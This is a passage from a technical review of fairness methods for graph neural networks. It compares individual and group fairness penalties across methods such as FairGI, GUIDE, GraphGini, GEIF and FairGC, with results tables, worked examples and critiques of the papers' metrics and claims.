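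The table compares FairGI with a plain graph convolutional network (GCN), a plain graph attention network (GAT), FairGNN, and GUIDE, which aims to equalize individual fairness across groups. Individual disparity is the Laplacian total over all pairs, including pairs whose members belong to different groups. The parity gap is in percentage points.

| Dataset | Method | AUC (%) | Parity gap | Individual disparity |
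|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-n | GCN | 74.0 ± 0.1 | 2.21 ± 0.61 | 899.5 ± 13.1 |
| | GAT | 74.2 ± 0.9 | 1.40 ± 0.64 | 880.9 ± 90.0 |
| | GUIDE | 74.7 ± 0.0 | 2.95 ± 0.11 | 101.8 ± 0.3 |
| | FairGNN | 75.6 ± 0.5 | 0.87 ± 0.38 | 192.3 ± 142.1 |
| | FairGI | 75.1 ± 0.1 | 0.63 ± 0.37 | 67.4 ± 13.7 |
| NBA | GCN | 74.2 ± 1.7 | 17.12 ± 7.10 | 17.9 ± 1.7 |
| | GAT | 72.5 ± 4.3 | 11.90 ± 8.94 | 20.8 ± 10.0 |
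| | GUIDE | 67.5 ± 3.4 | 13.89 ± 5.11 | 19.8 ± 10.8 |
| | FairGNN | 77.4 ± 1.1 | 1.19 ± 0.43 | 18.5 ± 23.7 |
| | FairGI | 79.3 ± 0.5 | 0.43 ± 0.28 | 0.08 ± 0.07 |
| Credit | GCN | 65.2 ± 6.6 | 14.55 ± 6.13 | 39.1 ± 6.7 |
| | GAT | 71.3 ± 1.6 | 15.95 ± 2.40 | 35.3 ± 15.4 |
| | GUIDE | 67.4 ± 0.0 | 13.88 ± 0.10 | 1.90 ± 0.01 |
| | FairGNN | 70.2 ± 0.0 | 3.91 ± 0.11 | 13.8 ± 0.7 |
| | FairGI | 68.8 ± 0.1 | 3.84 ± 0.22 | 1.84 ± 0.10 |

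FairGNN penalises only group differences, yet its individual disparity on Pokec-n was about a fifth of the plain networks'. It varied a lot between runs, but two standard deviations above its average is about 476, still far below the plain networks' disparity. On Credit, FairGNN's disparity was less than half theirs and varied little. On NBA, its standard deviation was larger than its average, so that result is inconclusive.

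GUIDE had a wider parity gap on Pokec-n than either plain network, but its equal-opportunity gap was smaller, at 0.80 points compared with 3.17 for the GCN and 2.86 for the GAT. Whether it improved group fairness on that dataset therefore depends on the measure used. On the other two datasets, its parity gap was close to the plain networks'. These results are only weak evidence that an individual penalty harms group fairness.

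Small differences in the parity gap also depend on the set-up. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Benchmark for Fairness-Aware Graph Learning*, measured a gap of 14.7 points for a plain GCN on Pokec-n, while *Bridging the Fairness Divide* reports 2.21. The benchmark used 265 features per person and the FairGI experiments used 59, which may partly explain the difference. The benchmark covers ten methods on seven datasets, but it scores group methods on group measures and individual methods on individual ones, so it can't show how a group penalty affects individual disparity.

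### Fairer treatment or smaller outputs

*Bridging the Fairness Divide* concludes that penalising differences within groups is enough to achieve individual fairness across the whole population. It calls this intuitive because people from different groups may differ a lot.

The weights make this explanation implausible for Pokec-n and NBA. The plain GAT's individual penalty on Pokec-n was at most 6.1 per group. With multipliers of 1.5 and 2.25 and an α of one billionth, the penalty adds about 0.00000002 to the loss, or about 0.00002 even if the published values are in thousands. FairGI was in effect another group-only method on these two datasets, so something other than its individual penalty must have lowered individual disparity.

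One possible explanation for the lower Laplacian totals is that the outputs shrank, since the total falls with the square of their scale. The covariance terms favor this shrinkage, because halving every output's distance from the average halves the covariance. Shrinkage alone would explain FairGNN's result on Pokec-n if its outputs were at about 47% of the GAT's scale, and FairGI's if its outputs were at about 28%. On NBA, where the covariance weight was highest, the outputs would have to be at 6% of the GAT's scale.

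Shrinking the outputs towards the cutoff wouldn't affect AUC or accuracy, because it changes neither the order of the outputs nor any decision. The prediction loss discourages it only up to a point, since giving everyone a probability of 0.5 gives a log loss of only 0.69. I think shrinkage is the more likely explanation for NBA in particular, where individual disparity was 260 times lower than the GAT's while AUC rose by seven points. I doubt that more even treatment of similar players alone could do that.

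Researchers have met the same problem when studying over-smoothing, the tendency of deep graph networks to make everyone's representations alike. They measure it with the Dirichlet energy, which is another name for the Laplacian penalty. *Rank Collapse Causes Over-Smoothing and Over-Correlation in Graph Neural Networks* (2023) found that the energy fell to zero solely because the representations shrank to zero. Rescaling the network's transformations to prevent this kept the energy from vanishing. *Analysis of Dirichlet Energies as Over-smoothing Measures* (2025) describes the reverse failure, in which representations become smooth across the graph without shrinking and the standard energy does not detect this.

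A measure that ignores scale would separate the two explanations. Sirohi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *GRAPHGINI*, use a weighted Gini coefficient,

Σ Sᵢⱼ × |zᵢ − zⱼ| / (2n × Σ |zᵢ|),

where Sᵢⱼ is the similarity of two people and n is the number of people. For Ana, Ben and Carla, with scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, it is 0.048, and it stays at 0.048 if all three scores halve. But it doesn't detect compression towards a value other than zero. If each score moves halfway towards 0.5, the coefficient falls to 0.023. The Laplacian penalty divided by the variance of the scores is 1.93 in all three cases, so it seems the better test. If this ratio is as high for FairGI as for the plain networks, the outputs only shrank or moved closer to one value. If it is much lower, FairGI treats similar people more alike relative to everyone else.

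Sirohi and colleagues still train with the Laplacian penalty because, they say, it is never smaller than their coefficient, but it can be smaller. For Ana, Ben and Carla, the penalty is 0.03 and the coefficient is 0.048. An engineer who trains with the penalty should therefore calculate the coefficient separately.

Shrinkage towards the cutoff can't fully explain the results on Credit, where α was 0.5. Removing the individual penalty there increased individual disparity, but it also increased the parity gap and the equal-opportunity gap. Both group measures depend on yes-or-no predictions, which wouldn't change if the outputs only moved closer to the cutoff, so the individual penalty must have changed some decisions.

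It could have done so usefully, by making the model rely less on features that separate both similar clients and age groups. Or it could have compressed the outputs towards a value on one side of the cutoff. If nearly everyone gets the same prediction, both group gaps are close to zero. Comparing the share of clients with a positive prediction with and without the penalty would help distinguish these two explanations. A share that moved close to 0% or 100% would point to compression.

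### Sharing the cost of balanced groups

Some graph networks use pooling, which keeps only the nodes that matter most for a prediction, computes on this smaller graph and then restores the other nodes. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fair Graph U-Net* that pooling can keep too few people from one group. Their method keeps equal numbers from each group, which raises the question of who is dropped to make room.

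Suppose the four highest-ranked people are three men and one woman. To select two men and two women, the network has to drop one of the men, and a fixed rule would always drop the lowest-ranked. Wang and colleagues instead choose at random among rankings that all balance the groups, and they adjust the probabilities to spread the risk of losing a place as evenly as possible. If the three men shared that risk equally, each would have a one-in-three chance of being dropped.

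The network also gathers the relevant people around someone using a random walk that is equally likely to step to either group. When it adds links to keep pooling from isolating anyone, a penalty discourages it from linking mostly within groups. The training loss also penalises a difference between the groups' average prediction errors, but no term compares similar people.

Wang and colleagues measure individual unfairness as the largest loss of position any one person suffers when the groups are balanced. This differs from FairGI's disparity, because two similar people can get very different scores without either losing position. The table compares the full method with a version that balances the groups without the lottery.

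| Dataset | Largest individual loss, balance only | Largest individual loss, full method | Parity gap, balance only | Parity gap, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Credit | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Bail | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Sharing the loss roughly halved the worst case and raised accuracy by two or three percentage points. The parity gap widened slightly on two datasets and narrowed on the third. The averages are reported without spreads, so changes of one point may be noise. Even so, individual fairness improved with little loss of group fairness, which makes sense because every ranking in the lottery keeps the groups balanced.

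### Building a graph from a table

Most lenders have a table of applicants with no links between them, but an engineer can create the links. In January 2026, Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2026), in *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness*, did this with a method called Fair Sheaf Diffusion. In its simplest form, it trains a logistic regression and then repeatedly moves each person's score towards those of the people they are linked to:

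new scores = scores − step size × (Laplacian matrix × scores).

This amounts to gradient descent on the Laplacian penalty, with no prediction loss to limit how far the scores move. The step size and the number of steps therefore determine the strength of the penalty, as λI otherwise would.

The links determine which kind of fairness the method encourages. Linking each person to their nearest neighbours, or to everyone within a fixed radius, brings similar people's scores closer together. For group fairness, the method adds an artificial node for each group, links every member to it and links the artificial nodes to each other, which should bring the groups' averages closer together. To encourage both kinds of fairness, it adds the Laplacian matrices with chosen weights.

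They prove that if the process runs forever, the scores satisfy all the fairness conditions at once. But on a connected graph with the plain Laplacian, only identical scores satisfy them all. The process therefore has to stop early to produce a useful model, and the proof doesn't establish how fair the scores are at that point.

In 100 simulations, nearest-neighbour links reduced the median difference between people's scores and their neighbours' average by 33%. The group nodes did worst on the parity gap they were meant to close and cost about 13% of median accuracy. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues then varied the settings one at a time:

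| Setting increased | Accuracy | Parity gap | Difference from neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step size | Fell | Fell | Fell |
| Number of steps | Fell | Little change | Fell |
| Number of neighbours | Little change | Little change | Fell |
| Radius | Little change | Fell | Fell |
| Weight on the group nodes | Rose | Rose | Fell |

In the last row, raising the group weight widened the group gap, the opposite of what an engineer would expect. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues found the group nodes unstable. They also tried replacing the separate steps with continuous time, which gave chaotic results. They recommend using separate steps and linking only similar people to each other.

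On German, COMPAS and Adult, they chose the settings that maximised accuracy minus the parity gap minus the difference from neighbours, weighting all three equally. The table shows the average change from ordinary logistic regression, in percentage points.

| Links | Accuracy | Parity gap | Difference from neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | −1.7 ± 1.5 | −13.2 ± 4.8 | −4.5 ± 2.5 |
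| Nearest neighbours and group nodes | −1.6 ± 1.2 | +0.9 ± 5.0 | −2.7 ± 3.2 |
| Fixed radius | −1.4 ± 1.2 | −5.8 ± 4.3 | −0.8 ± 2.0 |
| Fixed radius and group nodes | −0.1 ± 1.2 | +6.4 ± 4.9 | −0.5 ± 3.4 |
| Group nodes only | −2.7 ± 1.1 | −11.0 ± 4.0 | −1.7 ± 7.4 |

Nearest-neighbour links narrowed the parity gap most, although group membership was not used to choose them. The researchers attribute this to people's nearest neighbours coming from both groups, so that averaging over neighbours also mixed the groups. A fixed radius gave people fewer and less varied neighbours and narrowed the gap less. In some social networks, by contrast, people link mainly to their own group, so the same averaging can help or harm depending on who is linked to whom.

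Part of the result could also come from compression of the scores towards the average. Only a quarter of the people in Adult have high incomes, so compression would leave fewer people above the cutoff in both groups and narrow the gap between them. In the simulations, every feature had less importance in the graph models than in logistic regression, which is consistent with compression.

The same team has since proposed another way to add a group penalty. Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks*, start from the fact that repeated averaging removes sharp differences between linked people first and leaves gradual ones for longest. If those gradual differences follow group lines, the network settles on scores that do too. One of their three remedies adds a term to the Laplacian matrix Δ, so that the quantity being reduced becomes

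xᵀ(Δ + γzzᵀ)x = xᵀΔx + γ × (zᵀx)².

Here x is the list of scores, and z has positive entries for one group and negative entries for the other, scaled so that zᵀx is proportional to the gap in average scores. This builds the two penalties of the joint objective, a Laplacian penalty and a weighted squared group gap, into the network's averaging step. The other remedies dampen the graph patterns that correlate most with group membership. The team reports competitive accuracy and better fairness on simulated and real data.

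They suggest that a different z would let the same term handle individual fairness, by measuring how far people's scores are from their neighbours' average. But zᵀx sums the signed differences, so if one person scores 0.2 above their neighbours' average and another scores 0.2 below, the sum is zero and the term penalises neither difference.

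## Graph models that equalise individual fairness between groups

Some work on graph models uses "group fairness" to mean that every group has the same level of individual disparity, regardless of what share of each group gets a favourable decision. The individual-fairness ratio measures this by dividing the larger of two groups' individual disparities by the smaller, so 1 means the disparities are equal and 2 means one is twice the other.

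Sirohi and colleagues give a hiring example, in which the treatment of two highly qualified women should vary no more than that of two highly qualified men. This is reasonable because, in a group with erratic scores, a loan applicant near the cutoff is more likely to be refused while someone nearly identical is approved.

But the ratio can equal 1 while approval rates differ as much as possible. Suppose two applicants in group A score 0.80 and 0.70, two in group B score 0.40 and 0.30, and each pair has a similarity of 1. Each pair then has a disparity of 0.1² = 0.01, so the ratio is 1. With a cutoff of 0.60, the lender approves everyone in A and nobody in B. Sirohi and colleagues suggest that group fairness may also stop a company from being more selective with women than with men. Their ratio can't do that, because taking 0.2 off every woman's score doesn't change the difference between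 any two women's scores.

On real data, too, a model can do well by one meaning and poorly by the other. On Credit, GUIDE had a ratio of 1.00 in Sirohi and colleagues' tests, but its parity gap in *Bridging the Fairness Divide* was hardly narrower than the plain graph convolutional network's. FairGNN's gap in the same paper was far narrower, but Sirohi and colleagues measured its ratio at 1.33, against 1.32 for the plain network.

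### How GUIDE works

Song, Dong and colleagues proposed the ratio in *GUIDE* (2022) after examining two methods that reduce individual disparity without considering groups: Lahoti and colleagues' pairwise fair representations (PFR) and InFoRM, which *GFairHint* (2023) describes as a framework for correcting the input graph, the model or the finished results. *GUIDE* found that both methods reduced disparity more for the privileged group. This can happen because a penalty summed over all pairs doesn't distinguish between groups, so training makes whichever reductions lower accuracy the least.

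To compare groups, Song and colleagues multiply the squared difference between two people's outputs by the pair's similarity. They average this product over all of a person's pairs, including those with people from other groups, and then over the members of each group.

Including cross-group pairs can make the ratio improve when the model treats the groups more differently. Suppose the average disparity is 1 for pairs within group A, 3 for pairs within group B and 4 for pairs across the groups, and half of each person's pairs are cross-group. The two groups' averages are then 2.5 and 3.5, so the ratio is 1.4, compared with 3 for within-group pairs alone. If the model starts treating the groups very differently and the cross-group disparity rises to 40, the averages become 20.5 and 21.5 and the ratio improves to 1.05. An engineer who uses this version should therefore report the cross-group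 disparity separately.

GUIDE trains in two steps. First, an ordinary graph neural network computes a representation of each person from the features and links. An attention layer then learns how much each person's output should draw on each of the others, using these representations and the similarity matrix. The loss in this step is

total loss = prediction loss + α × individual disparity + β × ratio penalty,

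where the ratio penalty falls as the groups' disparities become more equal. The weight α corresponds to λI. The weight β takes the place of λG, but it does not act on the group gap. When Song and colleagues removed the attention layer and kept the same loss, individual disparity was higher, while accuracy and the ratio stayed about the same. The attention layer therefore helps similar people get similar outputs, and the loss is enough to equalise the groups.

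GUIDE needs group labels for training. *GFairHint* points out that these are not always available, for example in academic networks.

### When equal means worse

Suppose the disparity is 2 in group A and 4 in group B, a ratio of 2. Raising A's disparity to 4 gives the ideal ratio of 1, but A's members get less consistent treatment and B's members gain nothing. Lowering B's disparity to 2 gives the same ratio and helps B. The ratio penalty is the same for both solutions, so the individual penalty has to favour the second.

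Whether it does so depends on its weight. Let the ratio penalty be (r − 1)²/r for a ratio r, as in GraphGini, and let β be 1. Suppose lowering B's disparity adds 0.10 to the prediction loss, while raising A's adds nothing.

| Disparity in A and B | Ratio penalty | Added prediction loss | Total, α = 0.01 | Total, α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 (no change) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| 4 and 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
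| 2 and 2 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.30 |

Training makes A worse off at α = 0.01 and B better off at α = 0.05. The switch happens at α = 0.025, where the 4-unit reduction in disparity, weighted by α, equals the 0.10 increase in prediction loss.

A very small weight on the individual penalty may still be large enough, because the disparity is a sum over many pairs. For GUIDE on Credit, Sirohi and colleagues set α, the weight on this penalty, to 0.000005 and β to 1. With that α, the penalty would add about 0.2 to the loss at the plain network's disparity of about 39,000, and it adds about 0.01 at GUIDE's final disparity of 1,930.

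### GraphGini's measure and its group term

GraphGini, by Sirohi and colleagues, keeps the three-part loss but defines individual disparity using the weighted Gini coefficient from the previous section, which adapts a measure of income inequality.

GraphGini trains with the Laplacian penalty instead of this coefficient. Sirohi and colleagues argue that gradient descent can't minimise the coefficient directly, because it has no derivative where two people's outputs are equal. That is a weak reason, since ReLU, a standard component of neural networks, has the same kind of kink at zero. They also wrongly claim that the Laplacian penalty is never smaller than the coefficient. The error comes from equating the penalty with half the sum of weighted distances, when it uses squared distances.

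Like GUIDE, GraphGini has an attention layer. GraphGini's layer computes a relevance score for each of a node's neighbours, multiplies it by the neighbour's similarity to the node and takes the exponential. If two neighbours both have a relevance score of 2 but similarities of 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.4 and 1, so the more similar neighbour gets 88% of the attention.

For the group term, Sirohi and colleagues start from Nash social welfare, a rule that chooses the allocation with the largest product of people's benefits. They apply it to the two groups' disparities, a and b, and propose to maximise a × b. This reverses the sense of the rule, because disparity is a harm and a larger product means that similar people get less similar treatment. They then add the squared difference between the groups, which gives a quantity to minimise:

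(a − b)² / (a × b) = (r − 1)² / r, where r = a/b.

The term is 0.5 when the ratio is 2 and about 0.009 when the ratio is 1.1. Doubling both disparities doesn't change the term, so the final version no longer rewards higher disparity, but doesn't penalise it either.

The 2024 version of the paper also has a sign error in the individual penalty, which it writes as −Tr(ZᵀLZ). Minimising that term with a positive weight would push similar people's outputs apart. Disparity fell in the experiments, so the code presumably uses a plus sign, which is the correct sign for any implementation.

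Sirohi and colleagues claim that minimising the group term gives a Pareto optimal result, meaning that neither group's disparity could fall without the other's rising. This is false in general. Disparities of 4 and 4 bring the term to zero, its minimum, even if 2 and 2 is also possible and better for both groups. The proof considers only an alternative in which one group's disparity is higher, but it needed to rule out an alternative in which that disparity is lower. The claim still fails with the individual penalty added. In the table above, the training loss at α = 0.01 is lower for 4 and 4 than for 2 and 4, although 2 and 4 is better for A and no worse for B.

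In the abstract of the published 2026 version, Sirohi and colleagues still claim a Pareto optimal distribution and add that the Gini coefficient promotes equal opportunity. The coefficient doesn't depend on true outcomes, so this can't be equal opportunity as Hardt and colleagues define it.

The 2024 version adds up the disparities in each group without dividing by the number of pairs, so the result also depends on group size. If group A has 200 members and B has 100, and similar pairs are equally common in both, A has about four times as many similar pairs. For the totals to be equal, the average disparity per pair in A must be about a quarter of that in B. The Gini coefficient avoids this because its denominator also grows with the square of group size, and GUIDE avoids it by averaging.

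### Results on Credit and Pokec-n

Sirohi and colleagues compared GraphGini with earlier methods on three datasets and three types of graph network, running each experiment five times. They counted two people as similar if they shared many contacts. The table shows their results with a graph convolutional network on Credit and Pokec-n, both grouped by age.

| Dataset | Method | AUC | Individual disparity (thousands) | Individual-fairness ratio |
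|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | Plain network | 0.68 | 39.0 | 1.32 |
| | FairGNN | 0.68 | 23.3 | 1.33 |
| | PFR | 0.64 | 36.6 | 1.41 |
| | InFoRM | 0.68 | 2.41 | 1.46 |
| | GUIDE | 0.68 | 1.93 | 1.00 |
| | GraphGini | 0.68 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| Pokec-n | Plain network | 0.77 | 952 | 6.90 |
| | FairGNN | 0.69 | 364 | 6.29 |
| | PFR | 0.53 | 98 | 15.84 |
| | InFoRM | 0.77 | 230 | 6.62 |
| | GUIDE | 0.73 | 55 | 1.11 |
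| | GraphGini | 0.74 | 28 | 1.00 |

InFoRM's result on Credit fits Song and colleagues' finding, since total disparity fell and the ratio rose. But the rise is less alarming than it looks. If total disparity were the sum of the two groups' disparities, one group's would have fallen by 94.2% and the other's by 93.6%, so both would have gained almost equally.

By the same calculation, disparity under PFR on Pokec-n fell by 95% in the better-treated group and by 89% in the other, but the model's AUC was close to the 0.5 of random guessing. A model that has lost most of the information in its inputs can easily give similar people similar outputs.

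But training for individual fairness alone doesn't always widen the difference between groups. Across the nine combinations of dataset and network, InFoRM raised the ratio in five and lowered it in four. PFR raised it in seven.

FairGNN, which uses a group penalty, had lower individual disparity than the plain network in all nine combinations, but its ratio was higher in six. Smaller outputs could explain some or all of the drop in disparity, but shrinking all outputs equally wouldn't change the ratio.

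GUIDE and GraphGini brought the ratio close to 1 everywhere. Their overall disparity was also well below the plain network's, so they did not simply make the better-treated group worse off. Neither method lost AUC on Credit, but both lost three or four points on Pokec-n. InFoRM lost none on Pokec-n, but its disparity there was at least four times as high.

GraphGini's advantage over GUIDE is less certain than the table suggests. Its disparity of 0.22 on Credit, with the convolutional network, is an outlier. With the other two types of network, its disparities were 1.92 against GUIDE's 2.43 and 1.88 against 2.34. Even with the convolutional network, its disparity was 1.82 when the weights were fixed, so most of the gain came from gradient normalisation, which sets the weights automatically. Sirohi and colleagues also report a mean ratio of 1.00 with a standard deviation of 0.20 in that experiment,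 which is impossible because a ratio that can't fall below 1 can only average 1.00 if it barely varies. On Pokec-n, GUIDE's disparity varied by about 31 between runs, more than the difference between the two methods.

A further test casts doubt on what a ratio of 1.00 means. Sirohi and colleagues measured similarity by people's features, divided the people into clusters and calculated the Gini coefficient within each cluster. For GraphGini on Credit, the coefficients ranged from 0.038 to 0.259, almost a sevenfold difference, while in the plain network the largest was only 3.3 times the smallest. They report that the ratio fell from 1.35 to 1.00 in the same test, but don't make clear whether it compares these clusters or the original age groups. GraphGini lowered the coefficient in most clusters, but in the most unequal one it fell only from 0.265 to 0.259.

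### Equalising ranks instead of distances

Wang, Ulloa and colleagues, in *Individual Fairness with Group Constraints in Graph Neural Networks* (2024), measure individual fairness by rank. Their method, GEIF, makes two lists of the people most similar to a given applicant, one based on the inputs and one based on the model's outputs. Someone high on the input list should also be high on the output list.

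A person's score on a list combines their similarity to the applicant, divided by log₂(position + 1), with the average of the same quantity over everyone else on the list. GEIF divides the person's score on the output list by their score on the input list, then averages this ratio over all the lists on which the person appears. A result of 1 means the order hasn't changed.

Suppose three people have similarities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 to an applicant, and the model's outputs reverse the first two. The person who drops to second place goes from 1.16 to 0.94, a result of 0.81. The person who rises to first place goes from 0.90 to 0.96, a result of 1.06. An individual's result can therefore exceed 1, although Wang and colleagues state that their measure always lies between 0 and 1. When the results are averaged, one person's undeserved promotion can partly offset another's demotion.

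They compare groups by dividing the lower group average by the higher one, so 1 again means equal but 0.5 corresponds to an individual-fairness ratio of 2. The training loss has the same three parts as GUIDE's, with the ratio penalty

(r − 1)² + (1/r − 1)².

For a ratio of 2 this is 1.25, and for a ratio of 10 it is about 82. GraphGini's term is 0.5 and 8.1 for the same ratios, so GEIF penalises extreme inequality relatively more heavily.

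Wang and colleagues tested GEIF on a Facebook friendship network and on the German, Credit and Bail (US defendants) datasets. They reported averages over ten runs but no spreads. The table shows the effect of removing the ratio penalty, and higher is better in every column.

| Dataset | Group equality, no ratio penalty | Group equality, full method | Individual fairness, no ratio penalty | Individual fairness, full method |
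|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 0.26 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| German | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Credit | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Bail | 0.28 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.68 |

The penalty made individual fairness much more equal between the groups, but it worsened average individual fairness by 0.02 on each dataset. Accuracy changed by at most one percentage point.

The averages also allow a rough estimate of which group gained and which lost. *FairPGT* (Ghodsi, Seyedi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the larger gender group makes up 69% of the people in the German data. For the average to be 0.71 with group equality of 0.33, that group must have been treated better, scoring about 0.90 against 0.30 for the smaller group. With the ratio penalty, the scores are about 0.78 and 0.48. The smaller group gained more per person than the larger group lost, but part of the new equality came from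 treating similar people in the larger group less consistently.

These experiments support Song and colleagues' finding more consistently than Sirohi and colleagues' experiments do. PFR, InFoRM and REDRESS (a ranking method) all aim only at individual fairness, and on every dataset they made the groups less equal than a plain network did. FairGNN made them more equal on every dataset. GUIDE scored between 0.47 and 0.57, far from the near-perfect equality it achieves on its own measure. Groups with equal disparity on one measure can therefore differ twofold on another, so an engineer has to choose the measure before interpreting the ratio.

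### Clustering people without known outcomes

*FairGC* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to divide a population into clusters, such as a bank's customer segments, when there is no outcome to predict. It considers both individual and group fairness, and defines group fairness in two ways. The first gives each group the same fixed multiple in the Lipschitz condition, which is close to GUIDE's aim. The second requires each cluster to contain the groups in the same proportions as the whole population.

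FairGC computes two representations of each person and trains them to preserve the similarities between people. An adversary tries to predict the person's group from the average of the two representations, and a covariance term penalises any linear association with the group. The training loss has no term for making individual disparity equal between groups, so the individual-fairness ratio can improve only as a by-product.

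The ratio was a poor guide to the results. On Bail, two earlier clustering methods, SDCN and HSAN, both had a ratio of 1.03, but their individual disparities were 8,746 and 137. Different output scales may account for some of that difference, but it's impossible to tell how much from the ratio. Removing FairGC's adversary illustrates the problem more clearly. The table also includes Zhang and colleagues' balance score, which is higher when clusters reflect the groups' shares of the population.

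| Dataset | Balance, no adversary | Balance, full method | Individual disparity, no adversary | Individual disparity, full method | Ratio, no adversary | Ratio, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBA | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 1.29 | 1.27 |
| Credit | 0.50 | 0.63 | 44.4 | 37.0 | 1.77 | 1.73 |
| Income | 0.41 | 0.54 | 219.5 | 162.8 | 1.33 | 1.30 |
| Bail | 0.83 | 0.95 | 41.5 | 39.8 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

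On Bail, the clusters became much less balanced without the adversary, but the ratio stayed at 1.01, so an engineer monitoring only the ratio would have missed the change.

The adversary also lowered individual disparity on all four datasets. Smaller outputs are a less likely explanation than for FairGNN, because FairGC rescales each of the two representations to length 1 before averaging them. The adversary could still have made everyone's representations point in more similar directions, which would lower the total disparity without making similar people's representations any closer relative to those of other people.

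Zhang and colleagues' results include exceptions to their claim that FairGC consistently outperforms the other methods. On Credit, an older method called FNM had a balance of 0.80, compared with 0.63 for FairGC. On Income, a method called MAGI clustered people more accurately than FairGC (15.2% compared with 12.4%).

Ghodsi and colleagues, who use FairGC as a baseline, define group fairness only by the make-up of the clusters. Giving everyone the same probabilities of belonging to each cluster would satisfy this definition, so their loss includes a term that rewards confident assignments and clusters of similar size. Identical outputs cause a related problem for the individual-fairness ratio, because they reduce both groups' disparities to zero and leave the ratio undefined. When both disparities are close to zero, a negligible difference between them can produce a very large ratio.

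## Setting the two weights

A weight's effect depends on the size of the penalty it multiplies, so the weight alone doesn't show how much a lender cares about that penalty. On Credit, GUIDE's weights are 0.000005 for individual disparity and 1 for the ratio penalty. The first weight multiplies a total in the thousands, so the weights don't mean that Sirohi and colleagues valued equality between groups 200,000 times more than individual fairness.

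Multiplying the weight by the plain network's disparity shows how much the individual penalty would add to the loss before training has reduced it.

| Dataset | Weight on individual disparity | Plain network's disparity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 0.000005 | 39,000 | 0.20 |
| Income | 0.0000001 | 369,000 | 0.04 |
| Pokec-n | 0.00000025 | 952,000 | 0.24 |

The largest weight is 50 times the smallest, but the largest product is only about six times the smallest.

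### Putting both penalties on one scale

An engineer can make the weights easier to interpret by first training a model without penalties and recording its group penalty, G₀, and its individual penalty, I₀. The training loss then becomes

prediction loss + wG × (group penalty / G₀) + wI × (individual penalty / I₀).

This is the same objective as before, with λG = wG/G₀ and λI = wI/I₀. If the squared group gap starts at 0.0196 and the Laplacian total at 39,000, setting both wG and wI to 0.1 gives a λG of 5.1 and a λI of 0.0000026. Halving either penalty from its starting value then lowers the loss by 0.05.

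The starting values should come from a trained model. A network with random parameters often gives everyone nearly the same score, so both penalties are close to zero and dividing by them produces very large weights. The same problem occurs if the trained model's group gap is already tiny, but then the lender may not need a group penalty.

Setting wG and wI equal is still a choice about priorities. Halving a two-point group gap then counts as much as halving a twenty-point one, because both are 50% reductions. Halving the penalty narrows the gap by 50% if the penalty is the absolute gap, but by only 29% if it is the squared gap.

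### What one weight costs

Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression*, measured how much accuracy a model loses as the weight on a fairness penalty rises. They tried three penalties, all of which compare pairs made up of one person from each group and give more weight to pairs with similar true outcomes. The penalties differ in which errors can cancel out:

- The individual penalty squares each pair's difference in scores and then averages, so nothing cancels.
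- The group penalty averages the differences first and then squares the result, so a pair that favours group A can offset a pair that favours group B.
- The hybrid penalty, for yes-or-no outcomes, does the group calculation separately for people with positive and negative outcomes and adds the two squares. Errors can cancel only among people with the same outcome.

Suppose groups A and B each have one applicant who will repay and one who will default, and only pairs with the same outcome count toward the penalties. The model scores A's repayer 0.2 above B's repayer, and A's defaulter 0.2 below B's defaulter. The group penalty is zero, the individual penalty is 0.02 and the hybrid penalty is 0.08. The hybrid penalty is larger than the individual penalty only because it averages over fewer pairs, so the same weight would have a different effect on each.

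Berk and colleagues used linear regression for numerical outcomes and logistic regression for the other outcomes. The last column of the table shows how accuracy fell as they reduced the individual-fairness penalty.

| Dataset | Size | Outcome | Groups | Cost in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 32,561 | High income | Gender | Fairly steady |
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | Violent crime rate | Race | Fairly steady |
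| COMPAS | 3,373 | Violent reoffending | Race | Almost none, then steep |
| Default | 30,000 | Default on card payments | Gender | Almost none, then steep |
| Law School | 27,478 | Passing the bar exam | Gender | Fairly steady |
| Sentencing | 5,969 | Length of sentence | Gender | Fairly steady |

On COMPAS and Default, the model could remove much of the individual-fairness penalty with little loss of accuracy, but going past a threshold reduced accuracy sharply. On the other four datasets, each further reduction in the penalty lowered accuracy by about as much as the last. On every dataset, a high enough weight made the model give everyone the same score.

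Berk and colleagues used only one fairness penalty at a time, so their results don't show how the group and individual weights interact. But their individual penalty, like the earlier one on all cross-group pairs, is always at least as large as the matching group penalty, so a high λI would already produce much of the reduction in the group penalty that λG is meant to produce.

On most of the datasets, the group penalty reduced accuracy less than the individual penalty did, as expected, since it is less demanding. But on COMPAS and Default, reaching a low level of group unfairness sometimes reduced accuracy more than reaching the same level of individual unfairness. Berk and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. A model can satisfy the group penalty through cancellations that happen to work in the training data but fail on new people. To counter this, their procedure set a stronger penalty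 on large coefficients, which made the model less accurate. The individual penalty allows no cancellation, so it needed less of this correction.

Training a separate model for each group had the same weakness. It should have improved the trade-off, since separate models can do everything a single model can, but on held-out data it barely helped and sometimes made it worse.

### The price of fairness

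To compare datasets, Berk and colleagues defined a price of fairness. It takes the lowest error a model can achieve while keeping the penalty at or below a fraction α of its starting value, and divides this by the error without any fairness requirement:

price(α) = lowest error with penalty ≤ α × starting penalty / error of the unpenalised model.

If halving the penalty raises the mean squared error from 0.20 to 0.22, the price of fairness at α = 0.5 is 1.1. The price is 1 at α = 1 and never decreases as α falls.

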